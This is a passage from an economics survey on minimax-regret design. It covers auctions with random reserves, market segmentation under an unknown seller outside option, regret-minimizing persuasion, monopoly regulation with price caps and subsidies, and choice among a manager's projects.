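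Pooling sometimes gives the good to someone other than the highest bidder, which some sellers cannot do. If the highest bidder must win and a/b is above the lower cut-off, the best rule resembles a second-price auction with a random reserve, but the seller drops the reserve when all the other bids equal a. This rule performs noticeably worse than the unrestricted optimum, at least under the competitive ratio, and the gap widens with the number of bidders. A seller who maximises the competitive ratio always needs some pooling.

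### Selling several goods

Zhang extends the one-buyer solution to the sale of several goods to several bidders. Each bidder's value for a good has a known upper limit, which can differ from bidder to bidder, and his value for a set of goods is the sum of his values for each. Zhang allows any mechanism that lets every bidder take part without risking a loss, and judges each mechanism by its worst equilibrium.

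The optimal mechanism is a separate second-price auction for each good, with a different random reserve for each bidder. If a bidder's limit for a good is u, his reserve lies between u/e and u, with density 1/p at price p. The largest regret is the sum of each good's highest limit, divided by e.

Suppose a gallery sells a painting and a sculpture to two collectors. Anna would pay at most 100 for the painting and 20 for the sculpture, and Ben at most 60 for the painting and 50 for the sculpture. The gallery's largest regret is (100 + 50)/e, or about 55. For the painting, Anna's reserve lies between 36.8 and 100, and Ben's between 22.1 and 60.

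Koçyiğit, Kuhn and Rujeerapaiboon had already proposed separate auctions in which every bidder faces the same random reserve, based on the highest limit. This rule has the same largest regret as individual reserves but is worse for some values. If Anna does not want the painting and Ben would pay 40 for it, the gallery earns 17.9 on average with Ben's own reserve and 3.2 with the common one. Zhang proves that individual reserves never have a higher regret when everyone bids honestly, so the common reserve is dominated whenever the limits differ.

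To show that no mechanism has a lower largest regret, Zhang constructs a distribution that removes every advantage a more elaborate mechanism might exploit:

- For each good, only the bidder with the highest limit values it, so there is no competition.
- His value for it has an equal-revenue distribution, so no price does better than another.
- If he values several goods, those values rise and fall together, so the seller learns nothing more by offering the goods in different combinations.
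- Different bidders' values are independent, so one bidder's report says nothing about another's value.

In the earlier example of three bidders who each want a different good, selling everything as one bundle leaves a regret of at least 2, while the separate auctions never have a regret above 3/e (about 1.10).

With a single buyer, however, the two methods tie. Suppose he values each of two goods at up to 1. The seller can draw a separate price for each good between 0.37 and 1, or one price for the pair between 0.74 and 2, always with density 1/p. The largest regret is 2/e, about 0.74, either way. But if he values one good at 1 and the other at 0, the regret is 0.37 with separate prices and 0.74 with the bundle. In general, separate prices have a regret of

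min(v₁, 1/e) + min(v₂, 1/e)

and the bundle has a regret of min(v₁ + v₂, 2/e), which is never smaller. The bundle is therefore dominated, just as it was under max-min when the seller knew the average value of each good. Minimax regret can leave ties between good and bad designs too, and a seller should check for dominance under either criterion.

Zhang suggests that the result may explain why eBay, Sotheby's and Christie's typically auction goods one at a time. The theorem supports separate auctions only with random reserves. With a fixed reserve, the largest regret on each good is at least half the highest limit, compared with 37 per cent under the optimal rule, because Nature can always leave the seller with one interested bidder.

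The result also depends on the assumption that goods are worth no more together than apart. That assumption fails for some radio licences, which a telephone company may value more as part of a network. Zhang leaves open which mechanism minimises regret in such cases.

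## Designing information when the other side's outside option is unknown

A designer who controls information can minimise regret with almost the same lottery that a seller uses to set a price. One such designer is the purchasing group that does not know the seller's outside option, s. The group cannot rank its segmentations by max-min, but it can rank them by regret, and the solution builds on the segmentation that would be best if the group knew s.

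### The best segmentation for a known outside option

Let b₁ < b₂ < … < bₙ be the buyers' possible values and μⱼ the share of buyers with value bⱼ. Let p* be the price that a seller with outside option s would charge the whole market. A designer who knows s can give the buyers all the gains from trade beyond the seller's no-information profit, as Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved. Averaged over all buyers, that is

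U*(s) = Σⱼ μⱼ max(bⱼ − s, 0) − (p* − s) × (share of buyers with value at least p*)

The sum is the total gains from trade, the amount subtracted is the seller's profit, and U*(s) is the informed planner's payoff.

Their construction splits the market into segments. Within each segment, every price that equals some member's value earns the seller the same profit, and one of those prices is p*. The seller is then willing to charge the lowest value in the segment, so everyone worth serving buys. Her total profit is the same as if she had charged p* everywhere, and the buyers keep the rest of the surplus. Segment A in the purchasing group's example is of this kind for a seller with s = 0.

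The buyers' gain does not depend on the seller breaking ties in their favor. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a market in which 49 of every 100 buyers value the good at 1 and 51 value it at 2. A seller with no costs charges everyone 2 and earns 102, and the buyers gain nothing. If the designer groups the 49 low-value buyers with 48 of the others, the seller earns 97 from that segment by charging 1 and 96 by charging 2, so she charges 1 there and 2 to the remaining three buyers. She earns 103 in total, and the buyers gain 48.

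The design can fail when s differs from the value the designer assumed. If s rises slightly, the seller's profit falls by that amount on every unit she sells, and she sells more units at low prices. In a segment where all prices had earned the same profit, the highest price therefore becomes the best if s rises, and the lowest if s falls. So a designer who overestimates s still gets the low prices she planned for, while one who underestimates it slightly can lose the buyers' entire gain. This is why the members of segment A gained 200 when s was 0 and nothing when it was 1.

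### Guessing the outside option at random

Arieli and colleagues propose that the designer draw a random guess of the seller's outside option s and segment the market as if the guess were right. Suppose half the buyers value the good at 1 and half at 2. For s between 0 and 1, the total gains from trade are (3 − 2s)/2 per buyer. A seller without information charges 2 and earns (2 − s)/2. The difference is U*(s) = (1 − s)/2.

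To segment the market for a guess y, the designer puts all the buyers with value 1 in a mixed segment and adds a fraction 1 − y of the buyers with value 2. A seller whose outside option is exactly y earns the same there from a price of 1 as from a price of 2. If s is at most y, she charges 1, and the high-value buyers in the segment gain (1 − y)/2 per buyer in the market. If s is above y, she charges 2 and nobody gains. The regret is therefore

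- (1 − s)/2 if the guess is too low
- (y − s)/2 if the guess is right or too high

With a fixed guess y, regret is largest either when s is 0, where it is y/2, or when s is just above y, where it is (1 − y)/2. The best fixed guess is 1/2, which has a largest regret of 0.25.

Suppose the designer draws y between 0 and 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, with density 1/(1 − y). If the true outside option is s, the buyers gain only when y is at least s. Their average gain is the integral from s to 0.632 of (1 − y)/2 × 1/(1 − y), which equals (0.632 − s)/2. Subtracting this from (1 − s)/2 leaves a regret of 0.184 at every s up to 0.632. Above that point the buyers gain nothing, but regret is below 0.184 because the designer could have given them at most (1 − s)/2.

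| Outside option s | Informed planner | No segmentation | Fixed guess of 1/2 | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.316 |
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.066 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.184 |

The designer can draw a separate guess of s for each small slice of the market, instead of one guess for the whole market, and segment each slice accordingly. This produces a single segmentation with many segments. About 18 per cent of buyers end up in a segment where everyone values the good at 2. The others are in mixed segments, where the share of high-value buyers ranges from 50 per cent for a guess of 0 to 27 per cent for a guess of 0.632. A seller with s = 0.3 charges 1 in segments where that share is at most 41 per cent and 2 in all others.

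### The general bound

Arieli and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of buyers' values, a designer who guesses the seller's outside option at random can keep the largest regret to at most U*(0)/e, or about 37 per cent of what the buyers could gain if the designer knew that the seller had no outside option.

The exact regret from guessing y when the true outside option is s is hard to work with, so the analysis uses a simpler upper bound. If s is above y, the buyers' gain cannot be negative, so the regret is at most U*(s). If s is at most y, the seller charges no more than the designer expected, so the buyers gain at least U*(y) and the regret is at most U*(s) − U*(y).

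The designer then draws her guess with density

g(y) = −U*′(y)/U*(y)

starting at the point where U* begins to fall and ending at the point δ where U*(δ) = U*(0)/e. The integral of g is ln U*(0) − ln U*(δ), which is 1, so this is a proper probability distribution. The buyers' average gain at s is at least the integral from s to δ of U*(y)g(y). Since U*(y)g(y) is just −U*′(y), the integral equals U*(s) − U*(δ). The regret is therefore at most U*(δ), or U*(0)/e. When s is above δ, the planner herself could not have given the buyers more than that.

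Statisticians call g a hazard rate, the speed at which a quantity shrinks relative to what is left of it. The designer guesses more often in the ranges where the buyers' possible gain shrinks fastest.

Arieli and colleagues find it surprising that the bound depends on U*(0) and not on the shape of U*. A change of variables makes this less surprising. If we treat U*(s) as a buyer's unknown value and U*(y) as a price, guessing too low corresponds to charging more than the buyer will pay, which loses the buyer's whole value, and guessing too high corresponds to charging too little, which loses the difference. This is the seller's pricing problem with values up to U*(0), and its solution is a random price with density 1/p between U*(0)/e and U*(0). The shape of U* matters only for converting that price back into a guess. In the two-value example, a guess of y corresponds to a price of 1 − y for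 a buyer with value 1 − s, with all amounts halved.

The competitive ratio does not help the designer choose a policy here. In the two-value example, the planner's payoff shrinks to 0 as s approaches 1. To secure a fixed positive share of that payoff at every s, the designer would need a density proportional to 1/(1 − y) all the way up to 1, which is impossible because its integral is infinite.

### Is a random guess the best the designer can do?

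With two possible values, it is. The proof needs a distribution of s against which no segmentation does well, whether or not it comes from guessing. In the example, let the chance that s is at most t be 1/(e(1 − t)) for t between 0 and 0.632, so that s is 0 with probability 1/e. Then 1 − s has the equal-revenue distribution from the pricing problem.

In a segment where a share p of the buyers value the good at 1, the seller charges 1 only if s is at most 2 − 1/p. If that threshold lies between 0 and 0.632, the seller charges 1 with probability p/(e(1 − p)). The remaining 1 − p of the buyers then gain 1 each, so the average gain in the segment is p/e. For any other p, the average gain is at most p/e. Since p must average 1/2 across the market, buyers gain at most 1/(2e), or 0.184, on average under any segmentation. A planner who knew s would achieve an average of 1/e, or 0.368, under the same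 distribution of s. Every segmentation therefore has an average regret of at least 0.184, and its maximum regret is at least as large.

Nature's distribution must be chosen carefully, because a guess is not the best reply to every distribution. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of buyers value the good at 3 and one third at 4, and s is spread evenly over two ranges, 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3.5. The best segmentation has two mixed segments. In one, two thirds of buyers have the high value, and only sellers with s up to 1 charge the low price. In the other, about a fifth of buyers have the high value, and sellers with s up to about 2.7 charge the low price. No guess or mixture of guesses produces this segmentation.

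With three or more values, a random guess can fall well short. Arieli and colleagues solved one such case numerically, a market in which the values 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. This is the purchasing group's market on a smaller scale. Converted to the group's 90 members and values of 4, 8 and 12, the results are as follows:

| Segmentation | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| Segments A and B | 200 |
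| No information | 120 |
| Random guess, using equal-profit segments | 88 |
| Random guess, using segments picked by a computer solver | 82 |
| Best segmentation of any kind | 59 |

The group's U*(s) is 240 − 30s, so its random guess has density 1/(8 − y) between 0 and about 5.06. Several segmentations may be equally good for a given guess, and the choice among them accounts for the difference between 88 and 82. Getting down to 59 requires segments that are never part of the best plan for a known s. About a tenth of the members go into these segments, which mix values of 4 and 12 and leave out 8. In the best plan for a known s, every segment includes members whose value equals the price the seller charges without information. That price is 12 only if s is at least 4, and then she has nothing to gain from selling at 4.

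A random guess is therefore a safe rule that is easy to compute, but in this market its regret is about 50% higher than the minimum possible. Nobody has found the lowest possible regret for markets with more than two values. The obvious numerical method is a linear programme over all possible segments, but the size of that programme grows exponentially with the number of values.

### Using a limit on the outside option

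If the designer knows that s is at most some cap, she can sometimes lower the bound. Arieli and colleagues show that it becomes

U*(cap) × ln(U*(0)/U*(cap))

as long as U*(cap) is more than U*(0)/e. The designer draws her guess as before, except that she guesses the cap itself whenever the draw would have been higher. If the purchasing group knows that s is at most 2, it guesses 2 about 71 per cent of the time, and its largest regret is at most 52.

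The random guess never exceeds 5.06, so a cap above that has no effect on it. Under max-min, by contrast, the choice of cap determined the segmentation. A group that uses regret therefore doesn't need to decide whether to rule out sellers with an outside option of 7.

A designer can limit her regret even before she has measured demand. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, assumes that she knows only v̄, the highest value any buyer could have. If a seller with no outside option earns at most π from a single price, then at most a share π/p of buyers can have values of p or more. Adding up these shares over all prices shows that the total gains are at most π + π ln(v̄/π), which leaves at most π ln(v̄/π) for the buyers. This bound is largest when π = v̄/e, where it equals v̄/e. U*(0) is therefore at most 37 per cent of v̄, and the regret of a random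 guess is at most 1/e², or 13.5 per cent, of v̄.

### How the random guess does on average

The worst case may be rare, so Arieli and colleagues also simulated ordinary markets. They drew the buyers' values and the seller's outside option from the same distribution, either lognormal or Pareto, and approximated each distribution with fifteen values. Both distributions fit product price data well. In every case, the random guess gave the buyers an average gain close to the planner's, and the average shortfall was well below U*(0)/e.

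The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average shortfall can never exceed the largest one. The simulations also do not compare the random guess with the best a designer could do if she knew the distribution of s. If s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the two-value example, the planner gives the buyers 0.25 on average, the random guess gives them 0.10, and the fixed guess of 1/2 gives them 0.125, which is the most that any segmentation can achieve. The random guess therefore gives up a fifth of the attainable gain in return for a lower largest regret.

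Deng and colleagues study a designer who knows the distribution of the seller's cost but not the cost itself. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris had shown that when everyone knows the cost, segmentation can produce any combination of profit and buyers' gain in which the buyers do not lose, the seller earns at least her no-information profit, and the total does not exceed the gains from trade. These combinations form a triangle on a graph, and two of its corners can be impossible to achieve when the designer does not know the cost.

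The two-value example shows why. Suppose s is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The planner gives the buyers 0.5 when s = 0 and 0.25 when s = 0.5, an average of 0.375. A designer who segments for s = 0 gives them 0.5 when s = 0 and nothing when s = 0.5, while one who segments for s = 0.5 gives them 0.25 in both cases. Either segmentation gives the buyers 0.25 on average, and no other segmentation does better.

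Deng and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best segmentation for any weighting of profit and buyers' gain, but they do not give a formula for the region of possible outcomes. A designer with a trustworthy distribution of costs can therefore compute an exact answer, whereas one without such a distribution has a bound.

The designer may also be able to learn s. When she segments for a guess of s, she can infer from the seller's price in a mixed segment whether s is above or below the guess. If she meets the same seller repeatedly, she can halve the range of possible values each time. Arieli and colleagues note that this works if the seller does not look ahead. A forward-looking seller might set prices to mislead the designer.

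### Persuading someone whose standards are unknown

The same calculation applies when the designer wants a yes-or-no decision instead of a low price. In the earlier example, a firm whose product is good with probability 1/4 needs a regulator's approval. The regulator approves if the chance that the product is good is at least t, but the firm does not know t.

The firm designs a test that passes every good product and some bad ones. If a share q of all products pass, a product that passes is good with probability 0.25/q. The regulator approves it if this probability is at least t, which means q is at most 0.25/t. A firm that knew t would set q to 0.25/t, or pass everything if t were 0.25 or less. Without knowing t, the firm risks getting no approvals if it sets q too high and missing some it could have had if it sets q too low.

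The pass rate therefore acts like a price, and the highest pass rate the regulator will accept acts like the buyer's value. The firm minimises its largest regret by drawing the pass rate q between 0.37 and 1 with density 1/q and stating it on the certificate, which keeps regret to at most 0.368. If the firm instead reveals quality outright, its largest regret is 0.75, because a lenient regulator would have approved everything. If it discloses nothing, its largest regret is almost 1, because a regulator with t just above 1/4 rejects everything, although the firm could have had nearly every product approved.

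Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*. The sender has a product of one of n types, which the receiver either adopts or rejects. She knows how common each type is and how the receiver ranks the types, but not how much he likes or dislikes them. For every receiver with this ranking, her best plan is to pool the best products, up to some share of the total, under one message. So she again has only one number to choose, the share, and she draws it at random.

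The lowest possible regret depends on μ, the probability of the best type, but not on the number of types or the probabilities of the others. It is 1/e if μ is at most 1/e, and −μ ln μ if μ is higher. When μ is 0.9, for example, the regret is 0.095. To prove that no message scheme does better, Babichenko and colleagues let Nature make the receiver dislike all the other types equally and vary only how much he likes the best one.

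Under the ratio criterion, the sender can secure a share 1/(1 + ln(1/μ)) of what she would achieve if she knew the receiver's preferences. This share is 42 per cent when μ is 1/4 and 13 per cent when μ is 1/1000, and it approaches 0 as the best type becomes rarer. The regret stays at 0.368 throughout. The regret criterion does better here because the sender loses little in absolute terms when the receiver accepts only the best type, while the ratio criterion gives that receiver as much weight as any other.

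### When regret does not help either

Babichenko and colleagues also consider a sender who does not know the receiver's ranking. With two types, or with three equally likely types, she can keep her regret down to 1/2. With n types, the lowest possible regret is at least 1 − 2/√n, so it approaches 1 as n grows. Regret cannot exceed 1, which would mean that the receiver always adopts under the planner's scheme and never under the sender's.

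Suppose a product comes in 10,000 equally likely types. The receiver loves one of them, finds 100 unacceptable and slightly dislikes the rest. He loves his favourite so much that he will adopt the product if he knows only that its type is not one of the unacceptable ones. A planner who knew his tastes would tell him only whether the type is unacceptable, and he would adopt 99 per cent of the time.

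The sender does not know which type the receiver likes most or which types he finds unacceptable. If a message leaves only a few types possible, the receiver's favourite is probably not among them. If it leaves many possible, some of them are probably unacceptable to him. Babichenko and colleagues show that when Nature draws the receiver's tastes at random, he adopts at most 1 per cent of the time on average, whatever message he gets. The regret is therefore at least 0.98.

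Minimax regret is about as uninformative here as max-min was for the purchasing group. Doing nothing has a regret of at most 1, and even the best scheme has a regret of at least 0.98. The ratio is no better, since a regret of 0.98 implies that the sender can secure at most about 2 per cent of the planner's payoff. A designer can check for this problem by comparing the lowest possible regret with its upper limit, which is the planner's highest payoff in any state when no design can make a loss. If the two are close, the criterion gives the designer little reason to prefer one design to another. For the purchasing group, the limit is 240 and the lowest possible regret is about 59, so regret does help it choose.

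In such cases the sender needs to know more, but a little more can be enough. Knowing the ranking cuts her regret from nearly 1 to 0.368. If the product has k separate qualities, such as speed and battery life, and the receiver prefers more of each, the sender can announce whether the product is above the median on all of them. When the qualities are independent, this keeps her regret to at most 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.75 for two qualities.

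When the qualities are not independent, the regret can again approach 1 even with two qualities. For example, if faster models almost always have shorter battery life, the sender learns nothing about which model the receiver prefers from knowing that he likes both speed and battery life.

### When the uncertainty is slight

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, ask whether a very small uncertainty about the other side's preferences can matter to a designer. In their example, a job candidate is qualified with probability 1/2 and chooses how informative her references will be. The recruiter can reject her, offer a short-term contract or offer a long-term one, and these outcomes are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to her. He would reject an unqualified candidate. If he is sure she is qualified, he is almost indifferent between the two contracts, and she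 does not know which he slightly prefers.

Under the max-min criterion, the candidate plans for a recruiter who slightly prefers the short-term contract and so never offers the long-term one. Her best choice is to use vague references, which leave the recruiter either certain that she is unqualified or 75 per cent sure that she is qualified. She then gets a short-term contract two thirds of the time.

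| References | Payoff if he slightly prefers the long contract | Payoff if he slightly prefers the short contract | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague (max-min) | 0.067 | 0.067 | about 0.43 |
| Fully informative | 0.5 | 0.05 | about 0.02 |

The vague references protect her against a loss of less than 0.02 and cost her about 0.43 if the recruiter prefers the long contract.

Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, as the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, a sender who uses max-min ends up with what she would have earned with full knowledge exactly when a sender who minimises regret does, and that both succeed for all but exceptional combinations of payoffs. The example is an exception because the candidate's best outcome depends on the recruiter choosing a contract that is never strictly his favourite. A designer who is nearly certain of the other side's preferences can usually choose either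 criterion, after checking that her plan does not depend on a tie of this kind.

### Customers who do not always choose the better option

The three criteria can also lead to the same kind of design when the uncertainty is large. In *Less Rational, More Transparent*, Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026) study an online platform that knows what its products are worth to users and wants as many purchases as possible. A user buys with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), where x is the expected gain from buying. The platform does not know β. When β is 0, the user chooses at random, and as β grows, he comes close to always choosing the better option.

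If the platform knew that users were fully rational, it would put one badge on all the products above some cutoff and describe every other product individually, a policy economists call censorship. Feng and colleagues prove that some censorship policy is optimal under each of max-min, minimax regret and the competitive ratio, with only the cutoff differing. For each criterion, there is an optimal badge that covers no more products than the one designed for rational users and leaves users at least as well off.

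Suppose two thirds of the products are worth 1 more to the user than they cost, and the rest are worth 2 less, so the average product is worth exactly its cost. If the badge covers every product, a fully rational user who buys when indifferent will buy everything. A slightly less rational user buys only half the time when indifferent, but a marginally narrower badge would have persuaded him almost always. The broad badge therefore gets the platform only 50 per cent of what it could get if it knew β.

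The best badge under the ratio criterion covers all the good products and roughly 70 per cent of the bad ones, or about 90 per cent of the total. It guarantees a ratio of 89.96 per cent. Feng and colleagues show that the best badge's ratio is never lower than in this example, so a suitable badge always guarantees at least 89.96 per cent.

Max-min can leave many policies tied here, as it did in the sale of several goods. A user with β = 0 buys half the time whatever the platform discloses, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.5. In one example in *Less Rational, More Transparent*, every badge that covers between half and all of the products attains this guarantee. The regret and ratio criteria each give a narrower choice.

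The firm facing an unknown regulator needed to randomise because the regulator withholds approval entirely if the pass rate is even slightly too high. Feng and colleagues prove that, against any mixture of users, the platform's payoff rises and then falls as the badge covers more products, so the platform can do as well with one intermediate cutoff as with a lottery over cutoffs.

### Learning what the receiver believes

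Persuasion also depends on the receiver's prior beliefs. In *Learning to Design Information*, Li and Lin (2025) consider a designer who does not know these beliefs but meets the same receiver in T successive periods. In one example, a platform charges a business for each use of a language model and tells it how likely a request is to succeed, but may not know how optimistic the business was to begin with.

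Li and Lin use regret in a different sense, as the total shortfall over all T periods, and measure it against two benchmarks. The static benchmark is T times the most the designer could earn in a single period if she knew the receiver's belief. The dynamic benchmark is the most she could earn over all T periods with that knowledge, including by rewarding the receiver later for following her advice now, and it is never lower than the static benchmark.

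The designer learns the receiver's initial belief by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Each time, she sends a message that is possible in only two situations, with odds chosen so that the receiver's action depends on whether his initial belief was above or below some cutoff. She then searches the half of the range consistent with his action.

A receiver who looks ahead might act against his immediate interest to mislead the sender. To discourage this, she waits m periods before using what she has seen. If the receiver values each period at a fraction γ of the one before, and no period is worth more than 1 to him, he can gain at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ) by misleading her. When γ is 0.9, this bound is 9 without a delay and less than 0.05 with a delay of 50 periods.

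Once the sender has a good estimate of the receiver's outside option, she takes the plan that would be best if the estimate were exact and adjusts it to make following her advice strictly better for him. Without the adjustment, the plan typically leaves him indifferent, so a tiny error in the estimate could lead him to ignore her advice.

With these steps, her total regret over T periods grows no faster than a constant times (ln T)² against either benchmark. Her regret per period therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. For example, (ln T)²/T is about 0.05 for 1,000 periods and 0.001 for 100,000. The constant depends on the problem, so the bound is of little use for short relationships.

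Bringing the regret per period down to zero in every problem also requires an impatient receiver. Li and Lin prove that no method of learning does this if the receiver cares about the future as much as the present.

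## Regret in regulation and delegation

Regulators and company directors often have to govern someone who knows more than they do. They can commit to rules and observe what that person does, but not the alternatives that person rejected. Three recent papers solve such problems under minimax regret, and some of the resulting rules resemble ones that governments and firms already use.

### A monopolist with unknown demand and costs

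Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, study a regulator of a monopolist. The firm knows its costs and what consumers would pay. The regulator knows only the highest value any consumer could place on the good, which is 1 in the examples. Each consumer wants one unit, so the quantity q is the share of consumers who buy.

The regulator sees the firm's price p and quantity q, and her policy sets the total revenue the firm receives for each combination. If that is more than its customers paid, consumers cover the difference through their taxes, and if it is less, they get the difference back. The firm can always close and earn nothing.

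The regulator's payoff is consumer surplus plus α times the firm's profit, where α is between 0 and 1. An informed planner would have the firm produce the efficient quantity and pay it exactly its cost. Consumers would then receive the largest possible total surplus, so the planner's payoff is the same for every α. The regulator's own payoff is the total surplus actually produced minus (1 − α) times the profit, which gives

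regret = lost surplus + (1 − α) × profit

The firm can lose surplus by producing too little or too much.

Max-min does not help this regulator choose a policy. The good may cost more to make than any consumer would pay, in which case even the planner gains nothing, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. Leaving the firm alone guarantees 0, because nobody buys at a price above his value. Every price cap also guarantees 0, including a cap of 0, which would close any firm with costs. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, reject max-min for this reason and argue that a regulator should aim to protect surplus when there is some.

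### When only consumers count

Suppose α is 0, the regulator caps the price at k, and every consumer values the good at 1. If production is free, the firm charges k and serves everyone, and the regret is its profit, k. If the firm instead has a fixed cost of k, it can at best break even, so it may close. The regret is then the lost surplus, 1 − k.

No other market causes more regret than the worse of these two, so the largest regret is max(k, 1 − k). The best cap is therefore 1/2, with a regret of 1/2. No other policy does better, because if k is the most that a policy ever pays the firm, its regret is at least k in one of these two markets and at least 1 − k in the other.

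This result covers only policies that do not randomise. If every consumer values the good at 1 and the firm has only a fixed cost, a regulator could draw the cap at random, as the market designer drew her guess of the seller's outside option. If the regulator announced the cap before the firm decided whether to produce, her largest regret in such markets would be 0.368.

### When profit counts as much as consumer surplus

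If α is 1, only lost surplus causes regret, and an unregulated firm can cause a regret of up to 0.368. This happens when production costs nothing and every price from 0.37 to 1 earns the same revenue. The firm may then charge 1 and serve only 37 per cent of consumers. The lost surplus is the total value that the other consumers place on the good, which is 0.368.

A regulator who knew demand could pay the firm the full value of the good to its customers. The firm's profit would then equal the total surplus, so it would choose the efficient quantity. But a regulator who sees only that the firm sold q units at price p can infer only that the units' total value to customers is between qp and q.

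The best policy raises the firm's revenue to 1 per unit until the total subsidy reaches a ceiling of about 0.206. If the firm sells to 30 per cent of consumers at a price of 0.5, for example, it receives 0.15 from them and 0.15 in subsidy. If it sells to 60 per cent at that price, it receives 0.30 from them but only about 0.206 in subsidy, because of the ceiling.

The ceiling is also the minimax regret, which Guo and Shmaya's formula gives as

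max over q and p of min{−qp ln q, q(1 − p)}

The two terms are equal at the maximum, where q is about 0.539 and p about 0.618. Market revenue, qp, is then 0.333. The regulator must decide whether to pay a firm 0.539 for serving at least 54 per cent of consumers when they pay it only 0.333. Either choice can cost her 0.206:

- **Overproduction.** Suppose she pays it. The customers may value the good at only 0.333 in total, and the firm may have spent 0.539 to supply them. The waste is 0.206.
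- **Underproduction.** Suppose she pays less. It may be that 54 per cent of consumers value the good at 1 and the rest at between 0.62 and 0.33, so that they add 0.206 to its total value. If the firm has a fixed cost of 0.539 and cannot earn more than that, it may close, which loses a surplus of 0.206. If it has no costs and the policy pays it more for serving only the 54 per cent, it stops there and leaves the others unserved, which also loses 0.206.

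Overproduction can never waste more than the subsidy, which is why a ceiling of 0.206 keeps that regret under control.

### Between the two, and with some knowledge of demand

For values of α between 0 and 1, the best policy combines a cap with a subsidy. The firm can receive at most 1/(2 − α) per unit. If it charges less than that, a subsidy makes up the difference until the total subsidy reaches a ceiling. The last column of the table shows how well the regulator can do with a price cap alone, and follows from the bounds in the 2019 version.

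| α | Most the firm receives per unit | Ceiling on total subsidy | Largest regret | Largest regret, best price cap without subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | any, up to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

A regulator who cares mostly about consumers therefore loses little by using a simple price cap. The subsidy matters more as she gives more weight to profit.

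Knowing more about demand can also make the subsidy unnecessary. If every consumer values the good at 1/(2 − α) or more, a price cap at that level is optimal, because a firm charging the cap can sell to everyone. For example, if α is 0.5 and all values are between 0.7 and 1, the regulator needs only a cap of 0.67.

If the regulator knows the whole demand curve, she pays the firm a fixed share, 1/(2 − α), of the total value to its customers. The firm never produces too much, because it receives only part of the value of each extra unit. Her largest regret is the remaining share, (1 − α)/(2 − α), of the value that all consumers together place on the good. The constant-share rule in procurement has the same form, but the ratio criterion determines its share.

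By contrast, the regulator gains nothing from learning that the firm has a fixed cost and a constant cost per unit if it knows neither amount. The worst cases that determine the minimax regret all involve fixed costs alone.

Guo and Shmaya see their result as one explanation for the spread of price caps, which regulators began to use in the 1980s. They compare the subsidy to feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers of renewable electricity a price above the market price. At least 50 countries had such tariffs by early 2010. Spain's tariff attracted so much solar investment around 2007 to 2009 that payments reached as much as $26.4 billion and the government suspended it. Under their theory, the regulator would have capped the total subsidy. Germany had a similar safeguard that cut the tariff when capacity exceeded its target.

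The theoretical rules resemble real ones in form but not in level. The cap depends on the highest value any consumer might place on the product, which real regulators would find hard to estimate. The subsidy result also assumes that raising a pound in taxes costs consumers exactly a pound.

### Baron and Myerson's rule

The standard Bayesian answer is Baron and Myerson's rule, which also gave the procurement buyer her schedule when she trusted her conjecture. Their regulator knows the demand curve and the probability distribution of the firm's cost. If the firm has a constant cost c per unit, F(c) is the chance that the cost is at most c and f(c) is its density, the rule sets the price at

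c + (1 − α) F(c)/f(c)

The second term reflects the rent that the regulator must leave to firms with lower costs, as in procurement.

If all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, F(c)/f(c) is c and the price is (2 − α)c. The regret rule for known demand leads to the same price. A firm that receives a share 1/(2 − α) of its customers' value expands until that share of the last customer's value equals c, so that customer's value, and hence the price, is (2 − α)c. The firm's profit is also the same under both rules. A regulator who knows nothing about unit costs and minimises regret therefore acts like a Bayesian who considers every cost equally likely.

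The two rules differ when the Bayesian regulator knows more about costs. Suppose consumers' values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, α is 0, and the regulator knows that costs are evenly spread between 0.4 and 0.5. Under the Baron–Myerson rule, a firm with a cost of 0.45 charges 0.5 and serves half the consumers. Under the regret rule, it charges 0.9 and serves a tenth of them. Average consumer surplus is 0.127 under the Baron–Myerson rule and 0.047 under the regret rule. The regret rule does worse because it also guards against much lower costs, at which the firm could make a large profit.

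### Choosing among a manager's projects

Company directors often rely on managers to propose investments. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) assume that a manager knows which projects are available and that the director sees only those the manager chooses to propose. The manager cannot invent projects. Each project is worth u to the manager and v to the company, both between 0 and 1, and the director observes both values once the manager proposes it. The director can approve at most one project and commits in advance to the probability of approving each.

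Her regret is the company's payoff from the best available project minus its expected payoff from her decision. Max-min is uninformative again, because the manager may have no project, in which case every rule yields 0.

Suppose the manager can propose only one project, and he proposes new offices worth 1 to him and 0.5 to the company. If the director approves, she may miss a project worth 1 to the company that the manager has hidden. If she rejects, she may lose the only project available. Her regret could be 0.5 either way, so no rule without randomisation can guarantee less.

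Randomising helps if every project is worth at least m > 0 to the manager. If some projects may be worth little to the company, the minimax regret is R = (1 − m)/(2 − m). The director approves a project for certain if it is worth at least 1 − R to the company, and otherwise approves it with probability m/u, where u is the project's worth to the manager.

When m is 0.5, R is 1/3, so she approves any project worth at least 2/3 to the company and approves the offices half the time. The manager then expects 0.5 from proposing the offices. He would get at least that much from any project she is sure to approve, so he has no reason to hide one.

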